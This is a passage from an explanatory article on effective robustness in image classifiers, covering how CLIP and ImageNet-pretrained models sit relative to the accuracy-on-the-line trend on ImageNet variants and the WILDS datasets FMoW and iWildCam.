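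It is unclear how often a rising line hides an important failure. In the preprint of their aggregation paper, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, but in the abstract of the conference version they wrote only that it "can be". The weaker claim fits the evidence better. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, drawings and sketches, the largest inverse set was only 250 of 3,929 images.

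### Can a benchmark with a line test for shortcuts?

In their paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. They conclude that a benchmark meeting these conditions should not show a strong rising line, but most popular benchmarks do. Ordinary training often does as well on these benchmarks as methods designed to remove shortcuts, and according to Salaudeen and colleagues this may be due more to the benchmarks than to the methods.

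If no common shortcut fails between FMoW's training years and its later years, a method that removes shortcuts can help only a little on FMoW, so its failure to beat ordinary training there is not evidence that it would fail on other datasets.

FMoW is still a useful benchmark for some purposes even if models' accuracies fall on a line. Someone who wants to classify next year's satellite images needs to know how models do on later images, whether or not a shortcut causes the errors.

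The absence of a line isn't enough to make a benchmark a good test for shortcuts. On iWildCam, leaked photos and noisy scores for rare species can also blur a trend, and neither involves a model's reliance on misleading features.

Models can fall on a tight line and still use harmful shortcuts, because they may all rely on the same shortcut to the same degree, as in the example with equal weights. A more direct test is to change only the suspected shortcut in each image, such as the stain colour of a tissue patch, and count how many answers change.

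## How far above the line do pretrained models sit on ImageNet variants?

The best CLIP model of 2021 is about 6 points above the ImageNet line on newly collected photographs, and a smaller CLIP model is almost 30 points above it on sketches. Before CLIP, robustness techniques and extra training data had moved models at most two or three points above the line on such photographs. Most of CLIP's gain comes from the images it trained on, and much of the gain disappears when the baseline also accounts for a model's accuracy on similar images.

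### The five variants

Three of the variants contain photographs. ImageNet-V2 is Recht and colleagues' new test set. ObjectNet shows household objects against random backgrounds, rotated or from odd viewpoints, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes with photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The other two variants change the image style. ImageNet-R ("renditions") has paintings, sculptures and patterns in 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches. Where a variant covers only some ImageNet classes, researchers compute ID accuracy on those classes.

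ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because of how its makers chose the images. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The trend therefore bends sharply, and later studies often leave ImageNet-A out of their effective robustness plots.

### Before CLIP

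Taori and colleagues tested 86 models trained with a technique meant to improve robustness and 30 models trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. The linear fit was tight on both ObjectNet (R² of 0.95) and ImageNet-V2, so a gain of a few points above the line would have been visible, but the robustness techniques produced little or no gain.

Extra training data helped only slightly, and not in every case. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million images from a Google collection, was 1.1 points above the line, which narrowed its drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

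Effective robustness doesn't seem to depend on the number of training images. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, or on only 125 of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. They point out that these experiments cover only training sets smaller than ImageNet, so size could still matter for much larger ones.

Models rose above the line much more easily on ImageNet-R. One model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above it. An adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above it without extra data, and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same network without adversarial training. Robustness on artworks is therefore weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

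### Zero-shot CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption and dissimilar for other pairs. CLIP classifies a photograph zero-shot by putting each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" and picking the phrase whose list is most similar to the image's.

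The table gives accuracy in percent for the best CLIP model and for EfficientNet-L2, one of the best earlier models. The *linear probe* is a linear classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on ImageNet using CLIP's frozen features.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with linear probe | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
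| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |

Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will reach 64.4% on ImageNet-V2. Zero-shot CLIP, which has that ImageNet accuracy, scores 5.7 points higher than predicted. It also beats EfficientNet-L2 on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, although its ImageNet accuracy is 12 points lower. Across seven distribution shifts, two of them in video, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%.

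The linear probe was more accurate than the zero-shot model by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNet-V2, but less accurate on the other four variants. On ObjectNet it lost 6.1 points, 2.3 of them because the zero-shot model used ObjectNet's own class names. By the formula of Recht and colleagues, the probe is only about 1 point above the ImageNet-V2 line, so it is less robust than the zero-shot model by this measure, despite being more accurate on those images.

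Radford and colleagues saw the advantage fade gradually as they trained the probe on more ImageNet examples. This might be because a model that has never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there, but they said they couldn't confidently explain it. They also cautioned that a zero-shot model can still use shortcuts that work on both its web training images and the test images.

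### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the text prompts at test time, and the *contrastive* loss, which rewards the network for telling matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. They considered size already ruled out by earlier experiments with smaller training sets.

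To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one set of models on the images with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network made the models more accurate but no more robust.

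Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the variants, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

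Contrastive losses made little difference when the training images came from ImageNet. Changing the prompts sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random answers would. The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training set. A later study, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), supports this explanation. It reports high robustness for zero-shot models pretrained on any of six web collections, but not for those trained on ImageNet images with captions.

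However, no collection is best on every variant. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources with 5 to 15 million images each. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, gave the best results on sketches, and images from the forum Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources gave the same trend.

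When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on equal parts of YFCC and LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web, the models' robustness fell between that of models trained on either source alone. This was true whether they used 15 million images or all 30 million. The result suggests that diversity alone does not make models robust. A source seems to help mainly with the shifts its images suit, and mixing in other images dilutes the effect.

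### Are the variants in the web data?

Sketches and paintings are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. A CLIP model may do well on ImageNet-Sketch simply because it has trained on many sketches, perhaps including the test images.

Copies of test images in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on the ImageNet variants. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. They added ImageNet to a LAION subset of 200 million images, then removed every image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet image is. They did this separately for each variant. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models they trained from scratch on the data before and after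 the removal.

| Variant | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 43.7% |

After the removal, the model for ImageNet-Sketch had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the line predicts about 14% on sketches, and the model was still about 30 points above it. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design gets 42.3% on sketches with a lower ImageNet accuracy, so it is at least 28 points above the line.

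But removing close matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Of the 200 million images, at least 7.9% (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the training set from which the 2023 study had removed close matches to all the variants.

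CLIP models trained only on the 57 million images classified as natural did markedly worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". Their conclusion fits the results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and Radford and colleagues had suggested that creative content in the training data helped on ImageNet-R. It explains less about the results on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain ordinary photographs. A search found no reassessment from 2025 or 2026.

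Radford and colleagues also describe a case where the web data did not help. CLIP's training data contained almost no images like the handwritten digits of MNIST, an old and easy benchmark. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels.

### The result flips with the choice of ID test set

All the figures so far use ImageNet as the ID test set, although zero-shot CLIP models were not trained on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed how much this choice matters by plotting the same models twice.

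Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. They then built an ID test set from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled automatically by matching captions to class names. With YFCC accuracy on the horizontal axis, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models.

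For example, suppose two models both get 40% on ImageNet-V2. One was trained on ImageNet and gets 50% on ImageNet and 35% on YFCC. The other was trained on YFCC and gets 45% on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC. When the x-axis shows accuracy on the dataset a model wasn't trained on, its point is further left than the other model's but at the same height, so it looks unusually accurate on ImageNet-V2 for its ID accuracy.

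Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. They use the logit scale, on which the prediction for a model with accuracies *x* and *y* on the two ID test sets is

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = *w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *b*.

This describes a plane instead of a line, with *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* fitted by least squares to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. *Multi-ID effective robustness* is a model's OOD accuracy minus this prediction. In the invented example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with *b* = −0.1 predict 39.9% for the first model and 40.1% for the second, so neither is more robust.

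The method removed most of the apparent benefit of ImageNet training on CIFAR-10.2. The 89 ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points when CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution (ID) test set. Adding ImageNet accuracy as a second predictor reduced this to 0.56 points and raised R² from 0.981 to 0.996.

The table gives the average effective robustness, in points, of CLIP models trained only on YFCC or only on LAION. The first value uses ImageNet as the only ID test set, and the second uses both ID test sets.

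| OOD test set | YFCC, ImageNet only | YFCC, both | LAION, ImageNet only | LAION, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.69 | −0.16 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.90 | 0.89 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 2.59 | 0.77 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The "ImageNet only" figures understate the difference between the groups because Shi and colleagues fit the line to all the models, including the CLIP models. In the LAION comparison, the ImageNet models are on average 5.05 points below the line, so the two groups are about 11 points apart. When both ID test sets are used, the difference is almost zero.

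Some shrinkage is also automatic when the CLIP models are included in the fit, because least squares puts the plane through the middle of all the points. Heights near zero are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The improvement in fit is better evidence. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982, so a single plane describes models with very different training data.

Shi and colleagues also tested publicly available models that they had not used in the fit. The average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

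They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. This is convincing for ImageNet-V2, but for renditions it depends on what one wants to know. LAION contains millions of renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably contains some too. If so, controlling for LAION accuracy partly controls for accuracy on renditions. The plane shows that CLIP models do about as well on renditions as one would expect from their training, but this doesn't make them less useful for classifying drawings.

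The method can't settle the question for OpenAI's original CLIP models, because it requires a test set from the training data and OpenAI has kept that data private.

### The same problem on WILDS

On WILDS, the horizontal axis shows accuracy on the task's ID test set, so it too doesn't account for a model's pretraining data. A zero-shot model could be above the line because it handles the shift well, or because it lacks the advantage the baseline models have on images like their training data. Fine-tuning on the task should reduce this ambiguity, since the model then trains on the same images as the baseline models.

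Adding a second ID test set would be difficult. Shi and colleagues keep only the classes that all their test sets share, and ImageNet's everyday objects hardly overlap with tissue types or land uses. They also assume that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD data. On FMoW, satellite images from different years resemble each other far more than they resemble ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet accuracy may predict little about the shift.

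The bias found by Shi and colleagues makes models look more robust when their training data don't match the ID test set. A small gain in effective robustness for a pretrained model on WILDS could therefore come from this bias, especially when the model is used zero-shot. But the bias can't explain why a pretrained model would fail to rise above a WILDS line.

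## Does ImageNet pretraining lift models above the line on WILDS?

ImageNet pretraining lifts models above the line on iWildCam but not on FMoW. On both datasets, networks that start from ImageNet weights beat networks trained from scratch, on familiar and on new data. On FMoW the gain in OOD accuracy is only what the from-scratch line predicts from the gain in ID accuracy. On iWildCam the pretrained networks form a separate, higher line. (Camelyon17 has no stable line with or without ImageNet weights, so effective robustness means little there.)

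Nobody has established why iWildCam and FMoW differ. On iWildCam, the number of pretraining images seems to matter more than what they show. One proposed rule is that pretraining helps with new kinds of images but not with biases in the training data. This rule fits iWildCam but explains FMoW only with extra assumptions.

### More accurate but no more robust on FMoW

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on FMoW and plotted them with networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks were further up the same line. Koh and colleagues' default network, which also starts from ImageNet weights, was only 0.2 points above Baek and colleagues' line. That line may have been fitted partly to pretrained networks, which would hide part of any gap, but Miller and colleagues marked the two groups separately in their plots.

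If pretraining helped mainly in regions where models do badly, average accuracy would barely show it. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted all four combinations of average and worst-region accuracy on the two axes, and the pretrained networks stayed on the line in each.

Miller and colleagues found this surprising. A common explanation for the drop in OOD accuracy is that training on the task's images biases a network towards patterns that work better on the ID test set than on the OOD one. ImageNet weights are independent of both test sets, so one might expect a network that starts from them to be less biased.

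Their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that fine-tuning can remove this advantage. An ImageNet network can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without further training because each of the ten classes corresponds to some ImageNet classes. Before fine-tuning, the networks were above the CIFAR-10 line, on a trend closer to the diagonal where both accuracies are equal. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they were on the line. The same test isn't possible on FMoW because ImageNet has no matching set of land-use classes.

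### A separate line on iWildCam

Miller and colleagues trained ten architectures on iWildCam, each from scratch and from ImageNet weights, using four learning rates and three amounts of weight decay. They fine-tuned for 12 epochs and trained from scratch for 15, which was enough for every architecture to converge with at least some of the learning rates. The pretrained networks had higher macro F1 on both the ID and OOD tests, and their OOD scores were higher than the from-scratch trend predicts.

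The from-scratch line on iWildCam fits the data loosely, and noise in the ID scores makes it too flat, which favours models with high ID scores. Some of the gap could therefore be an artefact, but later experiments make it unlikely that all of it is. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, reproduced both lines and used pretrained networks from different stages of fine-tuning. These networks had a wide range of scores, so the comparison depends less on extending the from-scratch line beyond its data. They also found that networks pretrained on very few images were about as robust as networks trained from scratch, so the method doesn't make every pretrained network look robust.

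The reproduction isn't fully independent, because Ludwig Schmidt worked on both papers. Baek and colleagues used plain accuracy instead of macro F1 and found a single line for both kinds of network. Empty frames and common species dominate plain accuracy, so the results would be compatible if pretraining mainly helped networks recognise rare species at new cameras. None of the three groups reports testing this.

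### Weight decay

Weight decay also changes the trend on iWildCam. Among the fine-tuned networks, those trained with weight decay of 0.001 or 0.01 tended to lie above the line for networks trained without it. For networks trained from scratch, the measurement error was too large to tell whether weight decay had the same effect.

However, the networks with the highest scores on both tests used no weight decay. Choosing a network by its effective robustness could therefore mean picking one that performs worse on both familiar and new cameras. The coin-flip example near the start had the same problem.

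The Gaussian model offers a possible explanation. A shift that adds equal noise in every direction does the most damage to classifiers that rely on features with little variation. Miller and colleagues found that *ridge regularisation*, a penalty on the squared weights, made linear classifiers more robust to such a shift. Using a feature that varies little requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. Weight decay has a similar effect in a neural network, but nobody has shown that a change of camera resembles this kind of noise. On FMoW, changing the weight decay of ResNets didn't move them off the line.

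### Which pretraining images help on iWildCam

ImageNet differs from iWildCam's training set in size, number of classes and content, and any of these could explain the higher line. Ramanujan and colleagues varied them one at a time. They pretrained several families of convolutional networks on each version of the data, fine-tuned them on iWildCam and compared the resulting lines. They used both ImageNet and iNaturalist, which has 579,184 photographs of plants, animals and fungi in 5,089 classes.

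| Pretraining data | Effective robustness on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images from ImageNet or iNaturalist | lower than with more images, but well above training from scratch |
| 5,000 images | about the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet with classes merged into 232 | slightly lower than with all 1,000 |
| ImageNet with classes merged into 85 or 37 | no further drop |
| ImageNet with classes merged into 17 | a further noticeable drop |
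| ImageNet with classes merged into 5 | still well above training from scratch |
| Only objects, or only animals | about the same for both |
| Four times as many classes, or four times as many images per class | the same, with 60,000 images in total |
| All of iNaturalist instead of ImageNet | about the same |
| Computer-generated fractals | much lower than with photographs, but above training from scratch |

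The pretraining set of 25,000 images is only about a fifth of the size of iWildCam's own training set, so the robustness doesn't require pretraining on far more data than the task provides.

In this comparison, the length of training changes along with the number of images. Ramanujan and colleagues always pretrained for 90 epochs, so a network with 5,000 images went through about 1/256 as many training examples as one with all of ImageNet. The small sets may have failed partly because the networks trained too briefly. Training on the small sets for as many steps as on the full one would separate the effect of training length from that of the number of images.

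Most surprisingly, networks pretrained on ImageNet's inanimate objects had as much effective robustness on iWildCam, an animal recognition dataset, as those pretrained on its animals. Pretraining on animals did raise F1 scores slightly on both tests. Animals in the background of object photos could have weakened the comparison, but Ramanujan and colleagues checked 20,000 ImageNet images with expert-reviewed labels and found both an animal and an object label on only 1.1% of them.

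The variety of images within a class made little difference either. Ramanujan and colleagues built 16 broad ImageNet classes, such as "bird" and "furniture", and drew the images for each from four, eight or twelve narrower classes. With the total number of images fixed, the lines were almost the same. A similar experiment on iNaturalist gave the same result. This must have a limit, since repeating a single image would not work, as they note.

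*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than networks pretrained on Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap collection much closer to the test photos. Pretraining on both datasets didn't improve accuracy over ImageNet alone, though fine-tuning then took fewer epochs. This supports the view that pretraining images don't have to resemble the test photos, but the comparison doesn't measure effective robustness.

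The general look of the images does seem to matter, since fractals helped much less than the same number of photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues also generated pictures of the ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program. With 150,000 images, these worked as well as real photographs. With 1.2 million, they did slightly worse, perhaps because the generated objects tend to be centred and uncluttered.

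The differences found are more certain than the findings of no difference, because iWildCam scores are noisy enough that two lines a point or so apart could look the same. The experiments show that pretraining on animal photos has no large advantage over pretraining on object photos, but they could have missed a small one.

### Does the benefit fade during fine-tuning?

Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained networks have high effective robustness in the middle of fine-tuning and then lose it. If this also happened on iWildCam, the height of a line would depend on when fine-tuning stopped, and Ramanujan and colleagues could not have combined networks from different epochs.

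They therefore fine-tuned several ImageNet networks for 12 epochs and scored them during training. Each time, they computed the *residual*, the actual OOD score minus the one predicted by Miller and colleagues' line for pretrained networks. The residuals varied around zero, with no particular trend over the epochs.

On iWildCam, the networks gained accuracy during fine-tuning without losing the robustness that pretraining gave them. This differs from what Andreassen and colleagues saw and from the CIFAR-10 result, where fine-tuning brought ImageNet networks down to the line. The check covers only 12 epochs, so much longer fine-tuning could still gradually remove the benefit.

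### The camera-angle conjecture

Miller and colleagues conjecture that iWildCam and FMoW differ because of camera angles. ImageNet photos show things from many angles, while iWildCam's training photos come from fixed cameras. Pretraining may teach a network to recognise an animal from any side, which would help with photos from a new camera. This ability would be of little use on FMoW, because satellite images are always taken from above. Miller and colleagues mention that ImageNet might also teach a network to ignore lighting, pose and background.

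The results of Ramanujan and colleagues partly fit the conjecture. Photos of furniture and vehicles are also taken from many angles, which could be why they worked as well as photos of animals. But pretraining on fractals, which have no camera angle, lighting or pose in the ordinary sense, still gave some robustness, so camera angle can be at most part of the explanation.

A better test would pretrain one set of networks on objects photographed from a single angle and another on the same objects from many angles, with equal numbers of images. If the conjecture is right, only the second set should gain much on iWildCam. A search found no such experiment.

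### New kinds of images and biased training data

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose a more general rule of thumb. Pretraining can help when a model fails on shifted data because it extrapolates poorly, but not when it fails because it learned a bias in the training data. Extrapolation means handling a kind of image that the training data lacked, such as night photos after training on daytime ones. A bias might be a spurious correlation between an animal and its background.

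A theorem about logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, motivates the rule. Suppose the training examples have no component at all in certain directions. Let **w**₀ be the weights before training on the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training loss, then ends at

**w** = **w*** + (the part of **w**₀ perpendicular to all training examples).

The training data alone determine **w***, whatever the starting point, because each step adds a weighted sum of training examples to the weights. Such a sum has no component in directions the examples lack, so the weights keep their initial values in those directions.

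Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a classifier answers "deer" when a weighted sum of two features is positive. The first feature measures how deer-like the animal looks, and the second measures darkness, which is 0 in every training photo. Training gives the first feature a weight of 1 regardless of the initial weights. A random start might leave a weight of −2 on darkness, while pretraining might have set it to 0. A daytime deer photo has features (1, 0), so both classifiers compute a sum of 1. At night the features are (1, 1). The first classifier computes −1 and misses the deer, while the second still computes 1.

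The theorem also limits the benefit described in the Gaussian model section, where pretraining could align a classifier's weights with the direction of the shift. After fine-tuning to the minimum, the classifier keeps only the part of that alignment outside the span of the training data. Deep networks are less constrained because pretraining also changes which features they use on familiar images, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the pattern but doesn't prove it.

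Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule with four artificial shifts of ImageNet. They call a shift *in-support* if every new image could reasonably have appeared in the training data, and *out-of-support* otherwise.

| Shift | Training images | New images | Kind | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | half have a tint specific to their class | random tints | in-support | close to zero |
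| Class frequencies | half of the classes are rare | the other half are rare | in-support | close to zero |
| New tint | no added tint | random tints | out-of-support | substantial |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support | substantial |

The results fit the rule well. However, the baseline is weak because it consists of snapshots of one network between epochs 50 and 85, so it can't show how much separately trained networks would differ. The boundary between the two kinds of shift is also gradual. When 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, pretraining helped somewhat, perhaps because images with random tints were rare enough to be almost new.

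The comparison on natural shifts covered 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 78 models trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet, no pretrained model was more than 1.80 points above the line, including the largest, which had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-caption pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some pretrained models were far above the line.

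They then divided each shifted test set into images that look like ImageNet and images that do not. To do this, they trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart and used it to estimate, for each image *x*,

ratio = (probability of *x* under ImageNet) / (probability of *x* under the shifted source).

Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from both sources, this cutoff corresponds to a predicted probability of one in six that an image came from ImageNet.

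On sketches and artworks, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones, even after Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted the images to make both groups equally difficult. But only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy near 50% on them is almost 8 points either way. A moderate benefit on these images would be hard to detect. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining helped little even on the 8,080 images that the method counted as out-of-support, so an unfamiliar source is not enough for pretraining to help.

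### An FMoW experiment with a different result

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested FMoW, and their pretrained models did rise above the line. They argue that FMoW requires a model both to extrapolate to later years and to avoid biases that hurt it in some regions. They therefore fine-tuned a CLIP network to help with extrapolation and, to address bias, used *Deep Feature Reweighting*, which retrains only a network's last layer on data that give each region equal weight.

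The baseline was 100 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on between a quarter and all of the training images. The OOD score was worst-region accuracy. Each method gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images, which suggests they fix different problems.

This doesn't directly contradict Miller and colleagues, who used ImageNet weights. CLIP was trained on different images, with captions, and its version of ResNet-50 differs from the standard one in the baseline. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also trained the last layer alone before training the whole network. Any of these differences could matter, and the obvious comparison would be a network with the same design but ImageNet weights.

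The evidence that reweighting removes bias is also not clear-cut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer on the OOD validation images, which are balanced by region but also date from 2013 to 2016, later than the training images. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on later years. Retraining on balanced images from the original training years would show how much.

They found clearer evidence on bias in a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Of the women in the dataset, 24% are blond, compared with only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a clue. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave little effective robustness, but fine-tuning it on just 64 pictures gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Half of these pictures were copies of the other half with the hair colour changed, so only hair distinguished the two classes.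 All 64 showed women, and pretraining seems to have helped the model work on men too.

### Does this distinction explain FMoW and iWildCam?

The rule fits iWildCam easily. New cameras bring backgrounds that no training photo contains, so the shift is out-of-support and pretraining can help.

FMoW is harder to classify. Its shift is arguably mostly in-support, since all the regions appear in training and many buildings look much the same a few years later. Koh and colleagues suspected that a different mix of labels explains part of the large drop in Africa, which would be a bias in the training data. If the shift is mostly in-support, the rule correctly predicts that ImageNet weights give no effective robustness.

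But Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves treat the later years as an extrapolation problem. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes both datasets the same way, as combining values missing from training (new cameras, or new times and places) with unevenly distributed training data. If that is right, the kind of shift can't explain why ImageNet weights help on one dataset and not the other.

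The rule that pretraining *can* help with extrapolation can still be defended, because it doesn't imply that pretraining always helps. The benefit depends on what the network learned beforehand, and it may have learned little about satellite images from ImageNet. Pretraining can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a network that learned about tennis balls from ImageNet and remained sensitive to them after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class.

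This defence makes the rule much less useful for prediction, because one can always explain a failure of pretraining by saying either that the shift was in-support or that the pretraining data were unsuitable. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the iWildCam experiments, in which the content of the photographs hardly mattered.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested shifts that are more clearly out-of-support using DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They trained on one style and tested on each of the others. For most pairs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed about the same trend as networks trained from scratch. The clear exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. FMoW is therefore not unusual, and iWildCam may be the special case.

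The exception also behaved differently from iWildCam when Ramanujan and colleagues merged the ImageNet classes into 232. Effective robustness fell to about the level of training from scratch, whereas on iWildCam it changed little. The properties of pretraining data that matter may therefore depend on the shift.

Another possible explanation is that pretraining matters more when the task's own training data do less to determine which features the model learns. On iWildCam, a network trained from scratch can easily learn to rely on the backgrounds of the training cameras. Starting from features that already separate objects from backgrounds could prevent this. FMoW's training images come from all over the world, so what the model learns may depend less on its initial weights. This explanation agrees with the theorem, but nobody has tested it on the two datasets.

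One could test this explanation by fine-tuning on images from fewer places while keeping the number of images the same. If it is right, the gap between pretrained and from-scratch networks should widen on iWildCam as the number of cameras falls, and a gap should appear on FMoW when the training images come from only a few areas. Pretraining on other satellite images would test the rival explanation, that ImageNet is the wrong preparation for FMoW.

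A search found neither experiment, nor any study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison between the pretrained and from-scratch lines. Jeon and colleagues come closest, with more than 100,000 models on eight datasets, including FMoW and iWildCam. They also examine pretraining, but mainly compare how well methods perform under a shift, not how far models are from a line.

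## Do CLIP and later large models sit above the line on WILDS?

CLIP and later large models sometimes sit above the line, depending on the dataset and on how researchers adapt the model. On FMoW, a linear probe on CLIP's features stays on the line. On iWildCam, a classifier on CLIP's frozen features is close to a line through ImageNet-pretrained networks, while fine-tuned CLIP networks range from 4 points below that line to 7 points above it. On Camelyon17, CLIP can reach more than 90% accuracy at a new hospital, but there is no stable line to compare it with.

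These answers come from experiments dating from 2021 to 2024, which don't include DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. The answers may not hold for these newer general-purpose *encoders* (networks that turn an image into a list of features).

### A CLIP probe on FMoW

A linear probe leaves CLIP's features exactly as pretraining made them, so any robustness in those features should still be there. Miller and colleagues ran each FMoW training image *x* through publicly released CLIP models to get its features *f*(*x*). For each model they then chose the matrix **W** that minimises the sum, over all training images, of

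‖**W** *f*(*x*) − *y*‖²

where *y* is a list of 62 numbers, with a 1 for the correct land use and a 0 for every other. To classify a new image, the probe picks the class with the largest entry in **W** *f*(*x*).

These probes did not deviate significantly from the FMoW line. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure put CLIP above the line. The effect was smaller for a ResNet-50 than for a *vision transformer*, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate.

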